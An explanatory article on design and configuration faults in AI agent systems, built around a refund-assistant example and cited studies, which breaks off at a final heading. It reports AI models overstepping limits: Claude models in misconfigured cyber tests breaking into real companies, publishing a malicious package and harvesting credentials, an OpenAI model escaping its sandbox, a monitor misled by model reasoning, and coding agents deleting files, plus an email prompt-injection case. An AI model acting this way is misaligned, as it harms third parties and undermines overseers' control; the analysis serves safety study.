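# Design and implementation faults in AI systems: autonomy settings, permissions, tools, workflows, prompts and guardrails

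## The parts of an AI system and what counts as a construction fault

An AI system consists of a model and the instructions, software, credentials, checks and people around it. The *model* is the trained network, which turns text or other input into text. Most of the surrounding system is ordinary engineering. A *construction fault* is a defect in the design, implementation or configuration of that surrounding system. It can make the AI system act unsafely or break the rules of the organisation that runs it, even when nobody attacks the system and the model is capable of the task.

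Construction faults matter more when a model can act. In an *agent*, a model chooses actions, carries them out through tools, reads the results and continues, so a mistake in the system around the model can move money or delete records, where it might otherwise only spoil an answer. Developers already spend much of their effort on that surrounding system. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 57,780 development records from 30 popular open-source agents and found that 45.3% concerned the software around the model. The records include code changes, release notes and bug reports, so the figure measures where the work goes and is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave.

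### One request, step by step

A hypothetical online shop runs a refund assistant in its chat window. Under the shop's policy, the assistant may refund up to $100 within 30 days of purchase, and refunds above $100 need a manager's approval. This is a standard job. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes a sample test in which a support agent must verify a customer's identity, process a refund of no more than $100 and send a confirmation.

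| Part | What it is | In the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the operator places before the user's messages | The refund policy in plain English, the tone to take, when to fetch a human |
| Tools | Functions the model can ask the surrounding software to run | Look up an order; issue a refund; request a manager's approval |
| Workflow | The order of steps, hand-offs, checks and stopping rules | Identify the customer, find the order, test it against the policy, pay or ask, confirm |
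| Autonomy setting | The rule for which actions the system may take without asking a person | Refunds up to $100 |
| Permissions | What credentials and the network technically allow, whatever the instructions say | Read access to orders; a payment key that can issue refunds |
| Approval step | A point where an action waits until a person or another program accepts it | A manager's queue for refunds above $100 |
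| Guardrail | A check outside the model that blocks, changes or escalates an input, an output or a tool call | A program that compares each refund request with the $100 limit and the purchase date |

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle, bought twelve days ago for $80, leaks, and asks for the money back.

1. The *harness*, the ordinary software that runs the model, puts the input together: the system prompt, descriptions of the three tools and the customer's message.
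2. The model processes this and emits text. It cannot open the order database. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." Its output is a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments, here the order lookup and an order number.
3. The harness runs the lookup and sends the whole conversation back to the model with the result attached. The model never receives the code behind a tool. It has only the description that the builder wrote and whatever the tool returned.
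4. The model now requests a refund of $80. Before the harness carries this out, the guardrail compares the amount and the purchase date with the policy. Had the kettle cost $130, the request would have gone to the manager's queue.
5. The harness calls the payment service with the shop's key, and money moves.
6. The harness passes the result to the model, which writes a reply to the customer. That output contains no further tool request, so the loop ends.

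The key determines what step 5 can change. If the payment service accepts it for any amount on any order, the $100 limit exists only in the prompt and the guardrail. The *damage radius* is everything that one wrong action could alter or destroy with the permissions in force, and for this key it is far larger than $100. The guardrail's *miss rate* is the share of bad cases it lets through, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of good cases it blocks.

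The reply in step 6 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the model can write that the refund is on its way when the payment never went through. Anthropic therefore distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. A booking agent's transcript may include a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

The terms "harness" and "scaffolding" have no settled definitions. Chen and colleagues use "harness" for everything except the model, so it includes permissions and approvals. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* calls the system prompt and tool descriptions "scaffolding" and uses "harness" only for the loop that calls the model, handles tool requests and decides when to stop. The narrower sense of "harness" is more useful for tracing faults, because the people who write the loop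 are often not the people who write the prompt or grant access.

### Who sets each part

The model developer trains the model and decides, among other things, whose instructions take priority when instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one such ranking, in which every instruction has an authority level. Developers and users cannot override OpenAI's hard rules, but they can change a larger set of defaults. OpenAI says its specification covers "the model, not the entire product".

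The application builder writes the harness, the tools and the guardrails, and usually drafts the system prompt. The deploying organisation, here the shop, owns the refund policy, issues the credentials and picks the autonomy setting. The customer sends messages. One company may fill several of these roles, and the division of work varies between products. For instance, Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, so the builder only switches them on and reads the results.

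CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, proposes exactly one accountable party for each component. Its worked example is a customer-facing chatbot that leaks personal data after an attacker slips instructions into its input:

- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to such instructions and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for isolating one customer's processes from another's.
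- The application developer answers for the guardrails and data access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, defining what the chatbot could reach and having a plan for incidents.

Responsibility is harder to divide in practice than the rule suggests. CoSAI itself gives the maker of the agent framework "primary" responsibility for the safety controls around tool execution and the application developer "supporting" responsibility. Customers may hold only the organisation they dealt with responsible. CoSAI cites an airline whose chatbot contradicted its bereavement policy. A Canadian court held the airline responsible and made it pay the customer $812.02.

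### Faults, errors and failures

The terms that engineers in dependable computing use to describe how systems go wrong apply to AI systems with little change. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *failure* as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the judged or supposed cause of an error, and it stays dormant until some input or condition activates it.

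Suppose the shop's guardrail compares the number in the refund request with 100 and ignores the currency. This fault is dormant while the shop sells only in dollars. Then the shop opens a British site, and a customer there asks for a refund of £95, which is worth more than $100. The guardrail marks the request as within the limit, which is the error. The failure occurs when the payment service pays the refund without a manager's review. If the payment service enforces its own dollar limit, the error stops there. Avižienis and colleagues call such a second barrier protective redundancy. It prevents the failure but leaves the fault in the guardrail, where it could still cause a failure if somebody later removes the payment limit.

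The scheme applies at every level, because a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. If a model requests a $900 refund for an $80 kettle, the model has failed as a component, and its request is an external fault for the harness. Designers should expect any model to fail like this occasionally. *When Agents Fail* (2026) notes that some failures appear only when a particular model behaviour is combined with a particular harness. Deciding whether the model or its surroundings caused a given failure therefore requires separate evidence.

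*Out-of-policy behaviour* is an action or answer that the operator's rules forbid, whether or not it causes harm. A $60 refund to an honest customer on day 31 is out of policy even though it does little damage, while ten $90 refunds to a fraudster on ten separate orders may all be in policy. Out-of-policy actions are easy to overlook because nothing crashes, and the payment service processes $130 the same way it processes $80. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) includes this among fifteen failure modes, as output that is valid in form but breaks a business rule, and describes the result as silent failure.

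Policies can be faulty too. Avižienis and colleagues treat a security policy as a partial specification of the system, so when an action breaks the policy, the defect may lie in the system or in the policy. The shop's rule has this kind of defect, since it leaves open whether two $80 refunds on one order count as $160, and whether a manager may approve $150 on day 40. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, in a flight-booking test, found a loophole in the policy. The model failed the test as written but came up with a better solution for the user. Someone has to judge whether that was a fault and whose it was. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledged in 2004 that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

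### Wrong plan, wrong build, wrong setting

A *design fault* is a flaw in the plan, so the system has it even when built exactly as planned. For example, the shop might rely on a sentence in the system prompt to enforce its $100 limit and plan no check outside the model. An *implementation fault* is a mistake in building a sound plan. The approval step should wait for the manager, but the code treats a request as approved after an hour without an answer. A *configuration fault* is a wrong setting in a sound system. The developers raise the guardrail's limit to $1,000 for a test, and that value goes live.

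The division is useful mostly for finding the fault. Reading the settings can reveal the $1,000 limit, and comparing the code with the plan can reveal the one-hour approval. Neither inspection helps find the missing check, because everything matches the plan. Design faults are also the most likely to be deliberate. Avižienis and colleagues describe a class of deliberate but non-malicious faults, which generally come from trade-offs over performance, ease of use or cost. People often recognise these as faults only after the system has misbehaved. A shop that drops the approval step to shorten its queues is making this kind of trade-off. Configuration faults can arise during maintenance while the system is running, so a system can acquire one after passing its tests.

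System prompts are hard to classify this way because the same sentence can be plan, program and setting at once. The instruction "refund up to $1,000" in a prompt could be any of the three faults, depending on how it got there.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults, sampled from 13,602 issues and code changes in 40 open-source projects, and grouped them into 34 types. In Langflow, a toolkit for building agents, a wrong run configuration made a pipeline execute several times, with duplicate tool calls. If the pipeline had a refund tool, the same mistake could pay a customer twice. In MindsDB, an implementation fault hid errors raised by a deletion operation, so the software could carry on as if nothing had gone wrong. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in the outside software that a project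 depends on (21.9%).

These proportions probably do not hold for out-of-policy behaviour. Shah and colleagues studied problems that developers had noticed, reported and fixed. Of the 385, 234 came from frameworks and 37 from finished applications. Data and validation errors made up 22.7% of the symptoms, while anomalies in the agent's behaviour made up only 6.8%. A refund assistant that pays out $130 against policy raises no exception, so the fault is unlikely to appear in a framework's bug tracker.

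### How six cyber agencies sort the risks

Government guidance uses a different classification. On 1 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber centres of Australia (ASD's ACSC), Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document, ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, sorts the risks of agents into five classes and illustrates each with a scenario.

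- **Privilege.** The agent has more access than its job needs. A procurement agent holds broad rights over finance, email and contracts, and an attacker who takes over one minor tool inherits them all.
- **Design and configuration.** The organisation sets the system up insecurely. A support-ticket agent relies on permission decisions from start-up, and an attacker who compromises a third-party scheduling component gets from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
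- **Behaviour.** The agent acts in ways that its makers did not intend, or that somebody else can exploit. A patching agent with write access across the file system deletes firewall logs because a malicious insider tucked that request into an ordinary one.
- **Structure.** Trouble arises from the connections between agents and tools. A small flaw in coordination makes agents replan and hand off tasks repeatedly until resources run short, and later agents accept invented results as true.
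- **Accountability.** Nobody can reconstruct why something happened. Several agents jointly approve a payment, the logs are in fragments, and the wrong decision has no clear owner.

The "design and configuration" class is much narrower than its title suggests. ASD's ACSC and its partners list third-party components with excessive privileges, permission checks that run once at start-up instead of at every call, weak separation between agents' environments, and incomplete or outdated lists of what an agent may use. All of these concern access and isolation, so the guardrail that ignores currency and the approval step that accepts silence don't fit naturally in this class. The guidance covers other construction faults elsewhere, with flawed coordination under structure and badly defined tasks under behaviour.

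The agencies also write as defenders, and in their scenarios for privilege, design and configuration, and behaviour, an attacker causes the harm. Many of the underlying defects can cause harm without one. If the shop's harness checks who is a manager only once, at start-up, an employee who moves out of a manager's job at noon can go on approving refunds all afternoon in good faith.

Microsoft's *Reduce autonomous agentic AI system risk* uses the word "design" for an almost opposite set of risks. Its design risks are agents that stray from the user's task, a lack of points for human review, users who cannot see what the agent is doing, and people who do not know they are dealing with an AI. Agents with too many permissions and compromised components are classed as security risks instead. An organisation that has addressed the design risks in one document will therefore still have most of those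 in the other to address.

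## Telling a construction fault from a model fault

Suppose the shop's refund assistant pays back $900 for an $80 kettle. The model entered the wrong amount, and the guardrail let it through because somebody had left its limit at $1,000 after a test. To find which part caused the overpayment, an investigator can change one part, keep everything else fixed and see whether the failure goes away.

### Changing one part at a time

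The investigator needs a record of the failed run: the system prompt, the tool descriptions, every message and tool result, the settings and the model version. The investigator can use it to replay the run with one change, such as restoring the guardrail's limit to $100.

One replay is rarely enough when the model is involved, because a model's output varies between runs on the same input. If the model requests a wrong amount in 2% of runs, one clean replay after a change is almost no evidence that the change had any effect. If the change had no effect, 100 replays in a row would still be clean about 13% of the time (0.98 to the power of 100), and it takes about 150 to bring that below 5%. Investigators therefore compare failure rates with and without the change.

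The change also has to be a repair, which means the investigator must put the part into the state it was supposed to be in. Removing the refund tool would end the overpayments, but it would not show that the tool was defective. A repair therefore requires a written record of the intended state. The guardrail has one, because the policy gives a limit of $100. Models rarely come with such an exact specification, so the investigator often substitutes another model and checks whether it makes the same mistake on the same input.

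In the kettle case, both the guardrail and the model pass the test, because resetting the guardrail stops the overpayment and so does a model that requests $80. The fault therefore lies in both the system and the model. The overpayment needed both mistakes, so either repair prevents all of it, and it makes little sense to call the guardrail 60% responsible. Which part to repair first depends on how much work each repair takes and how widely it helps. The guardrail setting takes a minute to correct and will also stop wrong requests from future models, while a better model helps in places that have no guardrail.

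The test can also miss a cause. Suppose the system prompt and the description of the refund tool both wrongly give the limit as $1,000. If the investigator corrects only one, the model may keep calling the tool with amounts that are too high because the other still gives the wrong limit. Each text then looks harmless, so the investigator also has to test corrections in combination.

### One failed lookup, three sources

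Different faults can produce the same symptom. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a tool call that fails mid-task. In the refund assistant, this could be an order lookup that returns nothing useful.

| What went wrong | Change that makes the lookup work | Li and colleagues' label | Where to look for the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model invented an order number | The same call with the real number | Agentic | The model's choice of arguments, or the tool description it worked from |
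| The request was valid but the order service was down | The same request once the service is back | Non-agentic | The service, and the harness's handling of outages |
| The service sent a malformed reply and nothing checked it | A well-formed reply, or a check that rejects the bad one | Mixed | Both the service and the missing check |

The labels "agentic" and "non-agentic" do not correspond to "model fault" and "construction fault". Li and colleagues call a failure agentic when the agent, including its harness, could have avoided it. For example, they label a failure agentic when an agent ignores an error message and keeps repeating the failed call, but the remedies they propose are retry limits, monitoring and recovery logic, which are mostly software around the model. A service outage is non-agentic, and it is a construction fault only if the shop's system should have coped with it.

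Some evidence on repairs supports this. Li and colleagues inspected 50 failures from GitHub, a site where developers share code and track bugs, and found a visible fix for 17. Developers fixed all ten of the non-agentic failures outside the agent. Of the seven agentic failures, they fixed four in the agent and three by changing configuration, the framework or documentation. Seventeen cases are too few to give reliable rates, but they show that a failure blamed on the agent is sometimes fixed elsewhere.

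### The Claude cybersecurity evaluations

Telling a construction fault from a model fault was much harder, and mattered more, in a series of cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Claude models. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Irregular, an outside company, built the environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that the environment was a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. But the two companies had misunderstood each other, and the machines could reach the internet. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

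Anthropic went looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, whereas Claude's environment had simply been left open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 runs that found three incidents in six runs:

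- Claude Opus 4.7 made no progress against a fictional company whose name matched a real company's web address. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four, its written reasoning acknowledged at some point that the system was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 found a document that told the fictional company's staff to install a package missing from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It published a malicious package under that name. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that the model used to get further into that company's systems.
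- An internal research model could not reach its target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It said the models had been told they were offline, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

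The environment clearly passes the attribution test, since an offline machine could not have reached a real company. The model might pass it too, so this doesn't clear the model. Anthropic's case for clearing the models relied mainly on their written reasoning. In it, the models often called the internet a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what they believed. Opus 4.7 doesn't fit that account well, because it recognised that a system was real and carried on.

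By 31 August Anthropic had partly changed its position. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, and adds that the set-up of the evaluations contributed to the models' behaviour. On 9 September Anthropic published a full assessment in which it revised the July verdict and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now attributed the models' part in the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, in which a model is willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

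The assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the July review missed because its automated search overlooked some transcripts. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the exercise impossible to complete. The model tried to end the task with a command, but the command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it got into a third party's machine, harvested credentials and read one person's personal information. A working exit command would probably have prevented this, so the misconfiguration was a second construction fault, besides the open network. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe.

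### Replaying the transcripts with edits

The September assessment applied the attribution test to the three incidents from July. In a *resampling* experiment, researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, edit the model's input and let the model continue many times. Another AI model counts how many of the continuations still include the harmful action.

| Model | Edit to the transcript | Result |
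|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the network was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details | No clear change: it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | One line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated way to upload the package |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope | Stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came last, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
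| Research model | None, replayed from the point where it had originally stopped | Backed off within ten turns in 5.5% |
| Research model | The real company's details made to look fictitious | Backed off in 0% |
| Research model | Instructions that offered a way to end a broken task without penalty | Gave up in 100%, within four turns of finding its target gone |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the real company in about 69% |
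| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing a business that was years old | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Each model responded to a different kind of correction. Opus 4.7 had already written that the company was real, so more evidence of that changed little. The important question was whether it had permission, which it considered in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays. The research model usually gave up once it had a legitimate way to do so. Its decision to stop in the original run looks like luck, since it backed off in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic had cited that decision in July as a reason for cautious optimism.

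The results for Mythos 5 are the strongest evidence against the July account. In replays from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, signs of a real network raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. If a false belief had been driving the attack, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident separately, and they classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the systems as real in about 1% of its actions. The model was able to interpret the evidence, but the preceding context swayed its interpretation.

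The prompt and the harness also pass the test. A clear statement of scope or permission greatly reduced the harmful actions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and none of the original prompts contained one. However, a reminder stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came last, but in only 40% three turns later. That makes it a weak control for runs that lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

These experiments are limited because a resampled model starts from a transcript that already contains misbehaviour and may partly be continuing it. Also, another model invents the tool results in the longer replays, and AI graders classified most of the outputs. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage, which seems right.

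### Swapping the model

The researchers also kept the transcripts fixed and changed the model. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the package, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 always held back. So the model passes the attribution test here too. But newer models were not always better. In replays from the point where the research model began attacking neighbouring machines, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time.

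Anthropic rebuilt the situation from scratch to avoid starting from another model's misbehaviour. An AI auditor gave each model a misconfigured exercise on a simulated internet, where the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5.

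The auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour, which probably inflated all the rates, so the gap between about 80% and about 30% is better evidence than either figure alone. In every harmful run, the model had written that the situation was fake in some way, which was true in this experiment. Anthropic could not remove that problem, and it leaves some doubt about how the newer models would act on the real internet.

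The tendency also appeared outside hacking exercises. In simulated software and data engineering jobs that a model could not finish without crossing the boundary of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic traced part of the difference to Mythos 5's training, which left out some early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic had omitted them partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now calls the omission a mistake. A version trained from the same midpoint with more of these exercises had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5, on a scale where 10 is worst.

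### Several causes and several repairs

Missing guardrails were also a cause. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on its released models would have blocked all three of the original incidents. But the filters also triggered on the exercise's instructions, so leaving them on would have blocked the exercise itself. The check that Anthropic's coding product uses when it runs without constant approval would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

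A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but about 50% when the researchers hid the model's written reasoning from it. The monitor had also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated, so the guardrail failed because of the reasoning it was meant to catch.

Anthropic's final position is that a configuration error was the proximate cause and that it exposed a second failure, in the models. That seems right. People who run such tests should start with isolation, because it would have prevented all four incidents whatever the model did. But the models' tendencies still matter to people who use the same models elsewhere, without Irregular's network settings. The behaviour also did not depend on a false statement about internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos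 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately enabled internet access.

In August, Anthropic asked its testing partners for repairs that cover several of these causes. Before every evaluation, testers should verify that the environment is sealed and that the exercise can in principle be solved, because agents tend to look for other routes when a target is offline. Prompts should state what is in and out of scope and phrase limits as instructions. If the network turns out to be open, "You should not access the internet" still holds, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to doubt what it finds. Monitors should have the scope and end any run that goes beyond it.

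Nearly all the evidence on the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which built the models and wrote the prompts. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff. The investigation is set for an initial eight weeks, which the two organisations can extend. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), also written for METR, assesses a different document and relies on that document alone.

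### Two studies of fault records

To find out where failures in AI systems usually come from, Li and colleagues collected 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from 229 GitHub projects. They labelled 618 of the GitHub failures agentic, 568 non-agentic and 10 mixed, so the split was nearly even between the agent and everything outside it.

Tool problems were much more common in the GitHub records than in those from papers. Failures of an outside service or tool made up 26.3% of the GitHub records and 2.8% of the paper records, and misuse of a tool by the agent made up 14.9% and 2.8%. Planning failures were more common in papers, at 8.1% compared with 0.7% on GitHub. Li and colleagues caution that the contrast may reflect what people notice and write down, because a failed call leaves an error message that somebody can report, while a poor plan may leave nothing. It therefore may not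 mean that researchers neglect the tool problems that occupy developers.

The count of ten mixed cases out of 1,196 is probably far too low. Under the coding rules, each case gets one primary source wherever the evidence supports one, and a bug record tends to end once a repair works, before anyone tests whether a different repair would have worked too. If Anthropic had stopped in July, such a dataset would have listed the Claude incidents as failures of the environment.

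Shah and colleagues, whose sample also came from GitHub, looked for root causes. The two most common were mismatched data formats and changes in outside software, followed by problems tracking the agent's state (14.1%) and changes in the interfaces through which software calls a model (11.6%). State includes the conversation so far, the tool results and the record of steps taken. Problems tracking it were the root cause in 12 of the 24 cases where an agent behaved oddly, for instance by repeating steps or losing track of a conversation. The sample is small, but it is a reason to check what the harness gave the model before attributing such behavior to a model fault.

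Both studies depend on somebody noticing and reporting a problem. Shah and colleagues also filtered out problems that nobody could reproduce, which probably removed some intermittent model behaviour. They filtered out users' own mistakes too, such as a wrongly configured environment. If an organisation gave its agent the wrong settings, that would often count as a user's mistake, so the study probably undercounts configuration faults in deployed systems. One of the 145 practitioners they surveyed pointed to another gap, failures in which "the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong".

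Policy violations seldom reach a bug tracker, and the victims may not notice them. In the Claude incidents, the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed the intrusions. Bug reports also don't count the runs in which nothing went wrong, so the percentages in the two studies show the mix of reported breakages, not how common unsafe behaviour is. Anthropic's July review did include the total number of runs, and it found incidents in six of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That figure covers only the incidents its search found, in exercises that instructed the models to attack.

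## Autonomy settings and human approval

The refund assistant's autonomy setting lets it pay refunds of up to $100 without human approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and argues that developers can choose it separately from the agent's capability. The shop could use the best model available and still require a manager to approve every refund, or let a much weaker model issue $5 vouchers unsupervised.

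Autonomy also differs from permission. If the shop lowers the limit from $100 to $20, the payment key still works for any amount. Feng and colleagues similarly distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends largely on the available tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency but a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background.

### Five roles for the user

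Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role each leaves to the user. They illustrate all five with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model and its tools the same throughout.

| User's role | What the agent does with the request | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user does the research | Plans the work and decides when the agent acts |
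| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and takes some of the tasks, such as reading reports | Edits the plan, does the other tasks and can take over at any time |
| Consultant | Plans and does the research, and asks which literature to pursue | Gives feedback and can pause the agent, but cannot take over |
| Approver | Works alone until it needs a password, hits an obstacle or reaches a consequential action | Says beforehand which actions need approval, then accepts or refuses them |
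| Observer | Produces the whole report and works around any obstacle | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

More autonomy isn't always better. Feng and colleagues recommend the operator level for high-stakes expert work and concede that the risks of the observer level may outweigh its benefits in most cases. An observer also needs informative logs. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

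The levels don't fit the refund assistant well. They are defined as if the same person makes the request and supervises the agent, but here the customer makes the request and the manager supervises. The manager is an approver for refunds above $100 and at most an observer for smaller ones, so the assistant has no single level.

The label "approver" also doesn't specify how carefully the person reviews what they approve. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at that level. They also point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky may be about as dangerous as one that needs no approval.

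### Excessive agency

OWASP, an open community that publishes ranked lists of software security weaknesses, treats too much autonomy as one source of a broader problem. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a system in which an unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output can lead to a damaging action, whatever made the model go wrong. It gives three root causes:

- **Excess functionality.** The agent has tools that its job does not require, such as a document reader that can also delete.
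- **Excess permissions.** The agent's credentials reach further than the job requires, for example a database login that can write when the agent only needs to read.
- **Excess autonomy.** The system carries out high-impact actions without an independent check or a person's approval.

OWASP's main example combines excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. An assistant summarises a user's incoming email, but its mail plug-in can also send messages. An attacker's email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. A plug-in that can only read mail would prevent this. So would a login with read-only access, or a rule that the user must review and send every draft themselves.

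Any one of these repairs is enough, but the last depends on a person reading every draft. For an assistant that only summarises, the other two are clearly better because they remove a power it does not need. The refund assistant, however, needs the power to issue refunds. Once an organisation has removed the tools and access that a job does not require, it has to use the autonomy setting to control the dangerous powers that remain.

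OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its list of LLM risks in September, the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The data come from security incidents, so the ranking is weak evidence of how often agents overreach without an attacker.

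### Setting autonomy for each action

One autonomy level for a whole system is too coarse because the system's actions differ so much. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified about a million tool calls by customers' agents and judged that only 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. A setting strict enough for those calls will constantly interrupt people over harmless ones, and loosening it enough to be convenient lets the irreversible calls go through unchecked.

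Some products already vary the autonomy setting by action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that asks for approval before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask for confirmation or hand control to a person, who can change the details before the action runs.

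An operator can set the autonomy level for each action based on whether anyone can undo it, how much it could cost and how certain it is that the action is right. The shop might then use the following settings.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Possible loss | Main uncertainty | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give $80 of store credit | Yes, until the customer spends it | $80 | Little, since the order is on file | Act |
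| Refund $80 on day 12 | Rarely | $80 | Little, since the order is on file | Act |
| Refund $130 on day 12 | Rarely | $130 | Whether the claim is genuine | Ask the manager |
| Refund to a card other than the one that paid | Rarely | The whole refund | Whose card it is | Ask the manager |
| Refund every buyer of a recalled kettle | Rarely | Thousands of dollars | Which orders qualify | Ask once, with the full list |

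How engineers build a system partly determines whether an action can be reversed. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover from the damage, 40% involved permanent loss.

Zhong and colleagues then built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so the agent can work without asking and the user reviews the net result once. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The shop could do something similar by holding each refund for an hour before it reaches the payment service. Holding changes back does not help with leaks,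 because reading a password can't be undone, so the system still asks before it lets an agent read sensitive files.

An estimate of the possible loss has to count repeated actions. A limit of $100 per refund does not limit the total refunded, so the shop also needs limits per customer and per day.

Uncertainty often concerns the target of an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from an internal log of incidents with its coding agent. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been somebody else's. A rule that considers only the type of action would have allowed this, because the user did want a job cancelled. The setting should be stricter when the agent has guessed the target than when the user has named it.

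People also disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three language models act as reviewers and label 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. One model was told to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The pragmatic one marked 87 actions as safe and the cautious one marked 45. Overall agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models are a rough stand-in for people, but the result suggests that an organisation has to decide and write down how much risk it accepts, because reviewers will not all infer the same limit from the action itself.

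Exceptions to a setting can outlast the reason for them. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of Cursor, a coding tool, who turned off its protection against deletion so the agent could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. An exception made for one task should end when that task is finished.

### A rule for when to ask

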